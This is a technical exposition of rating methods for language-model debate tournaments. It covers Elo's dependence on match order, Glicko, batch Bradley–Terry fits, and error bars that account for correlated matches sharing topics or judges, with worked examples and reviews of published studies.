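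Averaging ratings over time removes most of their random fluctuation. *An Analysis* proves that, for a version of Elo that caps the ratings, the average over many matches comes close to the true strengths if the organiser discards the early matches and uses a small enough step. For two equal agents at $K = 32$, averaging the rating gap over 200 matches reduces its standard deviation from 76 points to about 24. A batch fit to the same 200 matches does about as well.

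How soon the averages become accurate also depends on who plays whom. *An Analysis* simulates two groups of 20 players in which only one pair can play a match between the groups. If all possible pairs play equally often, that pair meets about once in 381 matches, and the ratings adjust very slowly to the difference between the groups. Scheduling that pair much more often speeds this up greatly. An organiser who adds a batch of new agents faces the same problem if the new agents mostly debate each other.

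### Elo as online gradient descent

The results so far assume that true strengths exist and that the Bradley–Terry model describes the matches. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested that model on several datasets of real matches and rejected it for all of them, so they turn to a guarantee that doesn't assume it.

Elo forecasts the result of each match. Its loss on the match is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the result, with a draw counted as the average of a win and a defeat. This loss is small when the forecast was confident and right, and large when it was confident and wrong. A forecast of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693 whatever the result. Each Elo update is a gradient step that reduces this loss, so Elo is a form of online gradient descent with $K$ as the step size.

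The standard way to evaluate such a method is by its regret. Take the total loss of its forecasts over $T$ matches, and subtract the total loss of the best single list of fixed ratings, chosen with hindsight. If the step at match $t$ is $D/(G\sqrt{t})$, then

$$\text{Regret}_T \le \tfrac{3}{2}\,GD\sqrt{T}$$

Here $D$ is the greatest possible distance between two lists of ratings, no longer a rating gap, and $G$ is the steepest possible slope of the loss. In natural-logarithm units, Tang, Wang and Jin saw ratings stay within 5 of zero, or about 870 Elo points, which gives $D = 10\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ agents. $G$ is at most $\sqrt{2}$. The average regret per match therefore falls at least as fast as $\sqrt{N/T}$, up to a constant, if the step shrinks like $\sqrt{N/t}$.

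Multiplying the step by 174 converts it to a K-factor. Ignoring the constant, ten agents would need a $K$ of about 55 at match 100, 17 at match 1,000 and 5.5 at match 10,000. The step has to shrink because random movement in the ratings reduces accuracy. For two equal agents, this movement adds about 0.024 to the loss per match at $K = 32$ and 0.003 at $K = 4$, however long they play.

Elo's forecasts are guaranteed to become, on average, nearly as good as those of the best fixed Bradley–Terry ratings. This holds for any pairings and any results, even if the results are correlated or the agents' strengths change. But if the best fixed ratings forecast badly, as when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, Elo may forecast just as badly.

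With constants included, the bound on the average regret is about $21\sqrt{N/T}$. Forecasting 0.5 every time already keeps average regret at or below 0.693, so the bound is informative only when $T$ exceeds about 940 matches per agent, or some 9,400 debates for ten agents. Elo often does much better than this worst case, but a typical debate tournament is too short for the bound to be useful.

Low regret also doesn't imply a correct ranking. If A is 10 points stronger than B, a list that puts B 10 points ahead has a loss only about 0.002 higher per match. Pairs that rarely meet add even less to the total. Tang, Wang and Jin show that, with some pairings, Elo can put agents in the wrong order even when they have a consistent true order, the number of matches is unlimited and the step size shrinks to zero. The regret theorem bounds the loss over a whole sequence of forecasts, so it doesn't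 give error bars for any one agent's strength.

### Constant, shrinking and uncertainty-based steps

A constant $K$ suits competitors that change, because old results lose their influence at a steady rate. Frozen language models don't change, so discounting their old results discards useful evidence.

A shrinking $K$ lets the ratings settle, but it can leave a late arrival's rating wrong for longer. If $K$ falls with the number of matches in the whole tournament, an agent that joins ten others at match 1,000 gets a $K$ of about 17. After 30 matches against varied opponents, nearly half of the error in its starting rating remains. Basing $K$ on each agent's own match count avoids this, and the international volleyball federation's ranking works this way. However, when two agents have different K-factors, a newcomer can gain more points than its opponent loses, so the pool's average rating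 can change.

Glicko, which Mark Glickman introduced in 1995, bases the step size on how uncertain a competitor's rating is. Each competitor has a rating and a rating deviation, a standard deviation that measures this uncertainty. A larger deviation produces larger steps. Each match reduces the deviation, and time without matches increases it, since a human player's strength may have changed. Results against an opponent with an uncertain rating count for less.

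Suppose a newcomer enters with a deviation of 200 points and faces well-established opponents of about its own strength. Glicko's formula then acts like a $K$ of about 173 in the first match, 53 in the tenth, 21 in the thirtieth and 7 in the hundredth. The newcomer's rating adjusts quickly, while the established agents' ratings barely change. The deviation also provides an error bar, but Glicko treats every match as independent evidence, so the error bar is too narrow when debates are correlated.

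In practice, Glicko's predictions can be only slightly better than Elo's. Tang, Wang and Jin compared the two systems on eight match records, including games such as chess and Go as well as votes on chatbot answers. Glicko had the lower average loss on six of them, but the difference was never more than 0.007. On the chatbot votes, the losses were 0.6602 for Glicko and 0.6607 for Elo. Each model had about 23,000 votes on average, so its starting rating hardly mattered. A good choice of step matters more in a debate tournament with 20 matches per agent. If the organizers keep the complete record, they can use a batch fit and avoid choosing a step.

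### A tournament that keeps adding prompts

*Tournament of Prompts* describes DEEVO, a small system that improves prompts by evolution. In each generation, DEEVO pairs the prompts at random, holds a debate over each pair's outputs and uses the debate to create a new prompt from the two. The original prompts and all new ones start with a rating of 1000. $K$ is constant, but the paper doesn't report its value.

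The experiments began with 10 prompts and ran for 5 generations. Each prompt debated once per generation, so even one that survived throughout had only five rated debates. If $K$ were 32, about 79% of an error in a prompt's starting rating would remain after five debates against varied opponents. The ratings mostly reflect whether a prompt won its last few debates.

DEEVO reserves some places in the next generation for new prompts and fills the rest with the highest-rated prompts. The reserved places protect new prompts from older ones that have had time to collect points. The paper also says that older prompts' ratings become "sticky" as old results dilute recent ones. That happens with batch fits and shrinking update steps. It doesn't happen with a constant $K$, because a prompt's hundredth match can move its rating as much as its first.

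The paper reports that the average and highest ratings rose over the generations and takes this as a sign that the prompts improved. Selection alone would raise the average. Suppose all ten prompts are equally good, every verdict is a coin toss and $K$ is 32. After one round, five prompts are rated 1016 and five are rated 984. If the next generation consists of the five winners and five new prompts rated 1000, its average is 1008, although no prompt has improved.

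Better evidence comes from tests outside the tournament. On a set of customer-service conversations, DEEVO's final prompts reached 83.7% accuracy, against 77.3% for the best competing method. On a navigation task they scored 97.0, about the same as that method's 97.2. The correlation between ratings and correct answers was weak, at 0.156 for the highest rating, though single right-or-wrong answers are noisy enough to keep any such correlation low. Rough ratings may be good enough to discard poor prompts. We can't tell from the experiments whether the ratings helped, because none of them tested a version that simply keeps the winner of each debate.

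## Why match order changes the result

Two agents, A and B, both start at 1000 and debate ten times, with $K = 32$. Each wins five matches. If A wins the first five and B the last five, A finishes at 975 and B at 1025. If B wins the first five and A the last five, A finishes 50 points ahead. A batch fit gives them equal ratings in both cases, because their records are the same.

The gap appears because the number of points a win earns changes as the ratings change. A earns 16 points for its first win but only 11 for its fifth, because by then it is the favourite. B's first win is then an upset, so A loses 22 points, and A still loses 15 on B's fifth win. In total, A gains 67 points in the first half and loses 92 in the second.

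| Order of the ten results | A's final lead |
|---|---|
| A wins five, then B wins five | −50 |
| Alternating, A wins first | −10 |
| Alternating, B wins first | +10 |
| B wins five, then A wins five | +50 |

If two agents play each other and win five matches each, those wins can occur in 252 orders. The final gap between their ratings averages zero across these orders, with a standard deviation of about 20 points.

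### Late results count more

For two agents of similar strength that start level, the final gap after $n$ matches is approximately

$$D_n \approx K\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-a)^{\,n-i}\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if A wins match $i$ and −1 if B wins it, and $a = 0.0029K$ is the share of an error that one match removes. The influence of an old result fades at the same rate as a wrong starting rating. At $K = 32$, in a long series, the last 25 matches carry 91% of the total weight and the last 50 carry 99%. If the two agents have debated 1,000 times, the first 950 debates hardly affect the published gap.

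In larger pools, an agent's rating also depends on when it meets each opponent. Beating a strong agent earns 16 points in the opening match, when everyone has the same rating, but 24 points later, when that agent is rated 200 points above the winner.

Elo gives recent results extra weight, which suits a chess player, whose form changes, but not a frozen model. The model's debates may all have run in parallel, so the order in the log may only reflect which ones finished first. If the tournament program worked through a list of topics in order, the last topics count most.

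### The study by Boubdir and colleagues

Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) carried out the first systematic study of this problem for language models in *Elo Uncovered*. They simulated 1,000 independent matches between two models, setting one model's chance of winning at 0.51, 0.55 or 0.60, and higher in further runs. They then shuffled the same 1,000 results, reset both ratings to 1400 and ran Elo again. The wins and losses never changed, so any difference between runs came from their order. They tried K-factors of 1, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and compared the ratings from one order with averages over 100 orders, or up to 10,000 in some runs.

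The ratings were highly stable when model A's chance of winning a match was 0.60 or more. Near 0.50, ratings from a single match order often put the weaker model ahead, and a higher $K$ made this worse. Averaging the ratings over many orders made them more stable, but using more than 100 orders helped little. At 0.55, the averaged ratings consistently put A ahead.

The noise formulas for online Elo predict this pattern. The table gives the approximate chance that the weaker agent has the higher rating after 1,000 independent matches.

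| A's chance of winning | True gap | One order, K = 32 | One order, K = 8 | One order, K = 1 | Batch fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 7 | 46% | 43% | 31% | 25% |
| 0.55 | 35 | 32% | 17% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 70 | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With $K = 32$ and a win probability of 0.60 for the stronger agent, the weaker agent would still finish with the higher rating about one time in six, so a single match order is less reliable than the word "stable" suggests.

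With two agents and a constant $K$, early wins count least toward the final ratings. In the worked case, the agent that won early finished with the lower rating. Boubdir and colleagues also discuss the effect of early wins, but they suggest that a model that does well on the first prompts may keep an advantage through the cumulative effect of its early success.

Boubdir and colleagues also tested human verdicts, leaving out ties. The 2023 version of their paper used people's preferences between older open models on 400 prompts. Flan-t5-xxl won 64% of its matches against Flan-t5-xl, while Dolly-v2-7b won only 51% against Dolly-v2-12b. For the 2024 NeurIPS version, they switched to Chatbot Arena votes. They chose ten pairs of models with at least 300 decisive votes each and sampled 300 votes per pair, keeping the win rates almost unchanged. Claude-1, which won 59% of its votes against Claude-2.1,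 stayed ahead across different match orders and K-factors. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 won 51% against the June version, and their ratings were volatile with a single match order but steadier with 100 or more, especially at low $K$.

Their advice is to average over at least 100 orders, to use a small $K$ when models are close and a larger one when there is a clear winner, and not to assume transitivity. The first two points are sound for anyone who has to use online Elo, but 100 orders are too few for very close models at high $K$. At $K = 32$, the rating gap from a single order has a standard deviation of about 76 points, so the average over 100 orders still has a standard error of 7.6. If A wins 510 of 1,000 matches, its lead should be 7 points, and the average would put it behind nearly one time in five. At $K = 1$, the standard error is 0.8.

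### A transitivity test in which A never meets C

The warning about transitivity is based on simulations with three models, in which A plays B and B plays C, but A never plays C. Boubdir and colleagues set the win probabilities so that A is better than B and B is better than C, combine the matches in an arbitrary order, and check whether the ratings rank the models in the order A, B, C. They test four combinations of win probabilities and two K-factors (1 and 16), using ratings either from one match order or averaged over 100 orders.

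The paper's table flags two ranking failures, both in averages at $K = 1$. In one, A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 51% of the time, yet C is rated above B, 1361 to 1343. Four of the eight results from a single match order also rank the models incorrectly, but the table doesn't flag them.

The test could not detect a real cycle because A and C never played each other. A finishes above C in all 16 results, and the reversals are between neighbours that did play each other. A batch fit to these matches would reproduce both win rates exactly, because it can set one rating gap for each.

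The two flagged failures come from the starting ratings. All three models start at 1400. B loses heavily to A and drops quickly, while C plays only B, roughly breaks even and stays near 1400. B should then overtake C, but at $K = 1$ this takes a long time. Applying the average Elo update over 1,000 matches per pair gives ratings of 1500 for A, 1343 for B and 1358 for C, close to the reported averages of 1496, 1343 and 1361. B would need roughly twice as many matches to pass C. Shuffling the matches cannot help, because B falls behind in almost every order. At $K = 16$ the starting ratings no longer matter by the end, and all four averaged results rank the models correctly.

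Boubdir and colleagues repeated the exercise with Chatbot Arena votes, comparing the March GPT-4 with the June GPT-4 and the June GPT-4 with Claude-2.1. The ranking of the two GPT-4 versions changed with $K$ and the number of match orders. Their list of pairs also includes the comparison missing from this exercise, in which the March GPT-4 won 65% of its votes against Claude-2.1. These three models therefore form no cycle either, and the unstable ranking came from the near tie between the two GPT-4 versions.

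### Order noise and sampling noise

Two kinds of noise affect an online rating. Order noise comes from the sequence in which Elo processes a fixed set of results. Sampling noise comes from the results themselves, since another 1,000 debates between the same agents would produce a different number of wins. Shuffling removes order noise but not sampling noise. For two equal agents, 1,000 independent matches and $K = 32$, the standard deviations of the rating gap are roughly as follows.

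| Method | Order noise | Sampling noise | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 76 | 11 | 76 |
| Average of 100 orders | 7.6 | 11 | 13 |
| Average of 1,000 orders | 2.4 | 11 | 11 |
| Batch fit | 0 | 11 | 11 |

If A's true chance of winning is 0.51, it loses the majority of 1,000 matches about one time in four. Shuffling the matches cannot correct that record. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 6,800 matches, and more if the results are correlated.

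The simulations could separate the two kinds of noise because the true win chances were known. With human votes, Boubdir and colleagues treat the recorded win rate as the true one. In their sample of 300 votes, the March GPT-4 beat the June version 153 to 147. Two equally good models would produce a lead of six votes or more about three times in four, so the sample is weak evidence of which version people preferred. The averaged ratings are steady because every ordering of the matches contains the same six-vote lead.

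The same distinction applies to error bars. The ± figures that Boubdir and colleagues attach to their averaged ratings, such as 1528.5 ± 0.35, are standard errors across orders. They shrink towards zero as the number of shuffles grows, even without any new matches, so they don't measure how the ratings would change if more matches were played.

Error bars can also be too wide. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends resampling the match log with replacement 1,000 times, running online Elo on each resample and reporting the middle 95% of the ratings. Each resample changes both the results and their order. In the example above, this would give an interval of about 150 points either way, while a batch fit to the same matches is uncertain by about 22. The wide interval is right for a rating from a single run of online Elo, but far too wide for an average over many runs.

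In Chatbot Arena's early months, LMSYS's online Elo ratings varied too much. After trying different K-factors, LMSYS settled on averaging the ratings from 1,000 runs, each with the matches shuffled. It used the spread of those runs as confidence intervals, but later acknowledged that the intervals were too wide because they described a single run rather than the average.

### Shuffling compared with a batch fit

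Averaging over all possible orders gives every match the same weight. If A wins a share $w$ of the matches and B wins a share $l$, the formula for the final gap becomes

$$\bar{D} \approx 347\,\bigl(1-(1-a)^n\bigr)\,(w-l)$$

For close agents, a batch fit gives a rating gap of $347\,(w-l)$. The shuffled average therefore agrees with the batch fit once $(1-a)^n$ is close to zero, which takes about 50 matches at $K = 32$. The two can differ widely in a short tournament. After 20 matches at $K = 4$, the shuffled average gives only 21% of the batch-fit gap, because the agents started with equal ratings and those ratings have not yet moved far enough apart.

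Shuffled Elo and the batch fit also agree closely on real votes. When LMSYS moved from one to the other, the average ratings were very similar and the rankings were almost the same. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on 4,321 Chatbot Arena votes for 20 models. The mean squared error in predicting votes was 0.1238 for the average of 1,000 shuffled runs and 0.1234 for the batch fit. The main differences in rank were among three models of similar strength. Shuffled Elo put Koala-13b above Vicuna-7b, and the batch fit reversed them.

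Liu and colleagues blame Elo for giving too much weight to Koala's many wins over weak models. The starting ratings could also have contributed, but only if $K$ was very small. With about 432 votes per model on average, roughly 8% of the error in a starting rating would remain at $K = 4$ and 54% at $K = 1$. Either way, the two models were too close for 4,321 votes to settle their order.

In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) go further and advise against using Elo for language models at all. They ran Elo with $K = 3$ and $K = 5$ on 2,858 matches among 11 models and averaged the ratings over up to 1,000 match orders. The ranks of at least two models remained unstable. At 1,000 orders, the order noise in each average was below one point, so these models were either almost tied or still affected by their starting ratings, whose influence fades more slowly at $K = 3$.

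They also looked at sets of three models in which the first won most of its matches against the second, and the second won most of its matches against the third. On 244,978 Chatbot Arena matches, a batch fit ranked the three in that order 77% of the time, and Elo did so 68% of the time. On the smaller set, the figures were 57% and 53%. These percentages reflect both estimation error and real cycles, in which no ranking can match every result. Elo was at least as good as the batch fit at predicting how many held-out matches each model would win. Both methods scored 0.87 on one dataset, and Elo scored 0.90 against the batch fit's 0.82 on the other, though the paper's text and table disagree about which dataset was which.

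A better predictor doesn't make Elo's dependence on match order less arbitrary, though it may be worth having for its own sake. A batch fit uses the same model of wins and losses but gives one answer for a given set of results, so it needs no shuffling. Shuffled Elo's only advantage is that it can reuse existing Elo code. Shrinking the step size over time also reduces the effect of order but doesn't remove it. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* reports much smoother ratings on Chatbot Arena votes with this method.

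Many evaluators now use batch fits because sequential Elo updates depend on match order. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) reports a Bradley–Terry fit alongside Elo for this reason, and *PsychePass* fits all its ratings at once. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the published code for the Arena leaderboard, does the same.

*Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) shows how the uncertainty in such a fit can reflect sampling noise alone. It fits ratings to 87,958 matches among 167 competitors, then refits them to 1,000 resamples of the prompts, which gives intervals of about 30 to 39 points either way for its own models. Resampling whole prompts also allows for correlation between matches on the same prompt. Separate fits to two halves of the prompts give rankings with a correlation of 0.989.

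### When to keep the order

A batch fit assumes that strengths stay constant. An agent that carries memory from one debate to the next may get better with practice, or worse if its notes are misleading. Its early results then don't reflect its strength at the end of the tournament. The same is true of a hosted model if its provider updates it partway through. Shuffling the matches or fitting them all at once would hide the change.

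Online Elo can follow an improving agent, but with a delay. If the agent's true lead over a frozen opponent grows by one point per match, the rating gap lags about 11 points behind at $K = 32$ and 87 points behind at $K = 4$. The ratings are also noisier at $K = 32$. A batch fit over 100 matches would estimate the agent's average lead, which is about 50 points below its final lead.

*Matrix concentration inequalities for time-inhomogeneous Markov chains* (2026) gives conditions under which Elo provably tracks changing strengths. The proof assumes that strengths change independently of which agents play each other and which ones win. This could be true of a hosted model that its provider updates on a schedule, but it is not true of an agent that learns from its defeats.

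An organiser with a complete log has better options than online Elo. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) describes whole-history rating, which uses the date of every match to estimate how each competitor's strength changed over time. The organiser can also enter the agent as several competitors, for example one with an empty memory and one with the memory it had after 50 debates. If the organiser freezes each copy and runs new matches for it, a batch fit is appropriate again.

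Shuffling also helps to check whether an agent changed. The organiser runs online Elo once in the true order and many times in random orders. If strengths were constant and the matches independent, the result from the true order should be typical of the results from random orders. In the ten-match case, only 2 of the 252 possible orders produce a gap as large as 50 points, so chance would produce such a gap about 0.8% of the time. If B kept notes between debates, five defeats followed by five wins would be good evidence that it had improved relative to A. But if the last five debates were all on a topic that suited B, the topic could explain the wins just as well.

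## Matches that share topics, judges or opponents

Five wins on one topic are weaker evidence of an agent's strength than five wins on five different topics. Whatever helped the agent in one debate on a topic, such as knowing a good statistic, probably helped it in the others on that topic too. Elo and the batch fit don't take this into account, because both assume matches are conditionally independent. Debate tournaments usually break that assumption, often in several ways at once.

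### What conditional independence requires

Let a tournament have $N$ matches, and let $S_k$ be the result of match $k$, in which agent $i_k$ meets agent $j_k$. The matches are conditionally independent if

$$P(S_1, \dots, S_N \mid \theta) = \prod_{k=1}^{N} P(S_k \mid \theta_{i_k}, \theta_{j_k})$$

where $\theta$ is the list of true strengths. A batch fit maximises the right-hand side. The formula takes the pairings as fixed in advance, so tournaments that pair agents by their earlier results need separate treatment.

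The assumption is that match results are independent conditional on the agents' strengths. If we don't know A's strength, a win for A should raise our forecast for its next match, and ratings are meant to carry that information forward. The assumption fails only if A's win would also change the forecast of someone who already knew every agent's strength exactly.

A match's residual is the actual score minus the expected score, $S - E$. Under conditional independence, the residuals of different matches are uncorrelated. If A does better than expected against B on nuclear power, and also tends to do so against C on the same topic, the residuals of those matches are correlated and the assumption fails.

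Whether results are independent depends on what we already know. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) assumes that repeated comparisons of two models are independent once we know the user and the task. If we know only the models' average strengths, those repeats are still correlated because they share a user and a task.

### How one tournament breaks it

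Suppose seven agents debate 20 topics, and every pair debates every topic once before the same judge model. That makes 21 debates per topic and 420 in all. Each agent has 120 debates, six on each topic.

A topic that is hard for everyone has little effect on who wins, because both agents in a debate face it. Results on the same topic are correlated because topics suit some agents better than others. If each agent's strength varies between topics with a standard deviation of 130 rating points, the results of two of its debates on the same topic against different opponents have a correlation of about 0.1.

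The same judge decided all 420 debates. If it favors long speeches, agents that write them have an advantage in every match. Whether this violates the independence assumption depends on how we define strength. The judge's preference is already part of strength if we mean the ability to win before this judge, but it adds a shared error to all 420 results if we mean the ability to win before judges in general.

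Repeats of one debate are also not independent, whether the judge rereads the same speeches or the agents write new ones. The same is true of rounds in a longer contest. For this reason, *CodeClash* (2025), a software-engineering benchmark in which models compete over several rounds, names one winner for the whole tournament. The winner is the model that won more rounds or, if they are tied, the one that won a round most recently.

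When a match is repeated with the sides swapped, a debater's two results can be negatively correlated. In Moniri and colleagues' debates between identical models, nine in ten of these pairs were split, with each debater winning once, which implies a correlation of about −0.8.

A quirk that affects only some of an agent's debates breaks the independence assumption. If an agent's search tool failed during its debates on three of the topics, those 18 results share a cause that its rating doesn't account for. A habit that appears in all 120 of its debates, such as always citing statistics, doesn't break the assumption, because its effect is part of the agent's strength. Near-copies of one model can also do well or badly on the same topics.

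### Errors that average out and errors that do not

With enough topics, those that suit A roughly balance those that suit B. The ratings are then right on average, but less precise than their error bars suggest. With a single judge, no other judge offsets its preferences, so the ratings stay wrong however many matches the organiser runs.

For two agents of about equal strength, the variance of the measured rating gap is roughly

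$$\frac{\tau_T^2}{T} + \frac{\tau_J^2}{J} + \frac{347^2}{n}$$

for $T$ topics, $J$ judges and $n$ debates. Here $\tau_T$ is the standard deviation of the gap between topics and $\tau_J$ is its standard deviation between judges. If each agent varies by 130 points between topics, $\tau_T$ is about 184. Suppose that $\tau_J$ is 50.

| Debates between the two agents | From topics | From judges | From chance | Total standard deviation |
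|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 on 20 topics, one judge | 41 | 50 | 11 | 66 |
| 10,000 on 20 topics, one judge | 41 | 50 | 3 | 65 |
| 1,000 on 200 topics, one judge | 13 | 50 | 11 | 53 |
| 1,000 on 200 topics, ten judges | 13 | 16 | 11 | 23 |

Running ten times as many debates on the same topics reduces the total error by one point, while spreading the original 1,000 debates over more topics and judges cuts it by almost two thirds. The last row assumes that the ten judges have unrelated tastes. If all ten favour long speeches, the error from that shared preference remains.

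*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows an error of this lasting kind. The benchmark rates 21 models on how well they judge pairs of conversations. GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations and planted one flaw in one conversation of each pair. A judge got credit only if it named the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. GPT-5.5 came second as a judge, with a rating of 1867 ± 65. When the team used Claude Opus 4.7 to write the conversations instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges kept almost the same order. The ± 65 does not account for the choice of writer, because it measures variation among conversation pairs that were all written by the same model.

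### The design effect

When shared effects do average out, we can calculate how much wider the error bars should be. Take the $m$ matches that one agent plays on one topic. Suppose that each residual has variance $v$ and that any two of them have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their sum has $m$ terms of size $v$, plus $m(m-1)$ terms of size $\rho v$ for the ways of pairing two different matches:

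$$mv + m(m-1)\rho v = mv\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

If the matches were independent, the variance would be $mv$. The factor in brackets, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, is the design effect. It multiplies the variance, so error bars grow by a factor of its square root.

In the seven-agent tournament, $m = 6$. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is $1 + 5 \times 0.1 = 1.5$, and its square root is 1.22, so intervals should be about 22% wider. An agent's 120 debates provide as much information as 80 independent ones. Without this adjustment, a nominal 95% interval has about 89% coverage.

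| Matches per agent and topic | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% wider | 5% | 14% |
| 6 | 5% | 22% | 58% |
| 24 | 21% | 82% | 181% |

When many matches share a topic, even a small correlation between them widens the intervals substantially. In Wu and Aji's study, each kind of answer had 22 comparisons per question, so a correlation of 0.1 would widen the intervals by 76%. Adding more matches on the same topics helps only up to a limit. With 20 topics and a correlation of 0.1, an agent's debates cannot provide more information than $20/0.1 = 200$ independent ones, however many it takes part in.

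The design effect can also fall below one. It is 0.2 for side-swapped pairs whose two results have a correlation of −0.8, so treating those results as independent makes the intervals more than twice as wide as they should be.

Larger corrections are common when researchers score each model's answers separately. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated tests in which questions came in groups of 8 to 24. Correct standard errors for a model's average score were 1.4 to 2.1 times the naive ones across settings. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, cites work by Evan Miller in which the ratio could exceed three. The ratios should be smaller for matches with the same group sizes. Much of the correlation between separate scores comes from some questions being harder for every model, and that difficulty largely cancels in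 a match.

Significance tests need the same correction. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* uses a standard chi-square distribution to test its ratings against the possibility that every debate was a coin flip. With four debaters, the test statistic must exceed 7.8 for significance at the 5% level. A design effect of 1.5 would raise that threshold to about 11.7. The study's fractional scores lower the appropriate threshold, because they vary less than plain wins and losses.

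### One debate per topic or several

The design effect is a reason to spread a fixed number of debates over as many topics as possible. Aiyer and Shao describe a case in which this ranks two agents in the wrong order. Suppose agent A is 700 points stronger than agent B on a fifth of topics and 100 points weaker on the rest. Its average lead is $0.2 \times 700 - 0.8 \times 100 = 60$ points. But A wins 98% of debates on its good topics and 36% on the others, or 48% overall, so a batch fit puts it 11 points behind. Adding topics makes that estimate more precise but doesn't correct the order.

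The fitted rating is correct for predicting who would win a debate on a random topic, but not for estimating the average lead, because an agent with a 700-point lead wins only slightly more often than one with a 400-point lead. To estimate the average lead, the organiser needs several debates on each topic. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number required per topic grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average quality that the ranking must resolve.

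One of their methods converts $W$ wins in $d$ debates into a lead of $H_W - H_{d-W}$ in natural-log units, where $H_k = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k}$ and $H_0 = 0$. With five debates, a 5–0 result gives a lead of 397 rating points, 4–1 gives 188 and 3–2 gives 58. The method then averages these leads over topics. In the example above, five debates per topic would give an average lead of about zero, and ten would put A about 16 points ahead, so large differences between topics still take many repeats to measure. Public arenas rarely have such data. Aiyer and Shao note that 240,000 votes in Chatbot Arena came from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

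### Resampling whole topics

The cluster bootstrap estimates error bars without a formula for the correlation. A cluster is a group of matches that may be correlated, such as all the debates on one topic. For the seven-agent tournament, it works like this:

1. Draw 20 topics at random from the 20, with replacement. Some topics will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Take every debate on each drawn topic, including repeats and swapped copies. If a topic appears twice, its debates count twice.
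3. Fit the ratings to this new record.
4. Repeat 1,000 times or more.
5. For each rating gap of interest, report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Keeping each topic's debates together preserves whatever correlation they have. Resampling single debates would break it up and give intervals that are too narrow.

*Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), a benchmark of visual creativity in text-only models, resamples whole tasks in this way and refits its Bradley–Terry ratings each time. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) resamples whole debate motions. It checks the result with a regression whose standard errors allow for correlation within a motion, and the two methods give the same estimate to four decimal places. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French chatbot arena, resamples single votes for its main intervals.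 As a check, it also resamples votes in weekly blocks, which can catch changes that affect many votes at once.

The bootstrap works poorly with few clusters. With only ten topics, the resampled ratings vary about 5% too little on average, and a 95% interval should extend 2.26 standard errors either way instead of the usual 1.96.

### The cluster-robust variance

The cluster-robust variance achieves much the same thing with a single fit. Statisticians call it a sandwich estimator because of the shape of its formula:

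$$V = H^{-1}\left(\sum_g u_g u_g^{\top}\right)H^{-1}$$

Computing it starts with fitting the ratings and finding each match's residual. Adding up each agent's residuals within cluster $g$ gives the list $u_g$, which shows how many points each agent scored above or below expectation in that cluster. The middle matrix sums the squares and products of these totals over all clusters. $H$ measures how much information the matches contain about the strengths, and each match contributes $E(1-E)$. If the matches are independent and the model is correct, the middle matrix is about equal to $H$, and $V$ reduces to the ordinary variance, $H^{-1}$.

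With two agents, we can do this by hand. Suppose A and B debate ten topics six times each, and A wins 6, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0 times. A wins 30 of the 60 debates, so the ratings are equal and A's expected score on each topic is 3. A's surpluses are 3, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, −1, −2, −2 and −3, and their squares add up to 36. $H$ is $60 \times 0.25 = 15$.

The ordinary variance of the gap is 1/15, which gives a standard error of 45 rating points. The cluster-robust variance is 36/15², or 0.16, which gives 69 points. A common correction for the number of clusters multiplies this variance by 10/9 and raises the standard error to 73 points. Results vary across topics much more than coin tosses would, so the corrected standard error is about 60% larger than the ordinary one.

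RankJudge uses this method with each conversation pair as a cluster because, as Tang and colleagues explain, an ambiguous pair will fool many judges at once. But their fit also gives each pair a difficulty rating, which already accounts for how hard the pair is for judges in general. The clustering only has to account for the dependence that remains, such as when two related judges fail on the same pairs for the same reason. They don't report intervals without clustering, so we can't tell how much difference it made.

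### When topics and judges both repeat

How matches should be clustered depends on what the organiser wants to generalise to. If the ratings should hold for new topics, matches should be clustered by topic. When groups are nested, with several debates per topic and several verdicts per debate, the larger group is the safe choice. Ten motions about energy policy may need to form one cluster if agents perform similarly on all of them.

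*CoArena* (2026), a design for an arena that compares computer-using agents, clusters matches by judge. Each task appears in only one match, so clustering by task would put each match in its own cluster and change nothing. Most debate tournaments instead use one judge model and repeat a few topics many times.

If several judges each assess debates on several topics, neither choice is enough. Clustering on topics misses the link between two debates on different topics before the same judge, and clustering on judges misses the link between two judges' verdicts on the same topic. A two-way variance covers both:

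$$V = V_{\text{topic}} + V_{\text{judge}} - V_{\text{topic and judge}}$$

The last term clusters on each combination of topic and judge. We subtract it because the first two terms both count matches that share a topic and a judge. The formula needs a good number of both topics and judges.

The interval is unreliable when there are few judges, so *CoArena* publishes one only if judges outnumber the agents being rated. In its worked example, five agents receive 211 votes. If each vote had come from a different person, the top agent's rating would be 1140, with an interval from 1073 to 1206. *CoArena* would publish no interval if the same three people had cast all the votes.

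Clustering by judge fails completely when there is only one judge, because all the matches form a single cluster. At the best fit, each agent's residuals add up to zero, so the sandwich formula gives a variance of zero before any correction for the number of clusters. Verdicts from one judge can't be used to estimate how much another judge would have changed the ratings. An organiser with two or three judges can at least publish a separate set of ratings for each judge.

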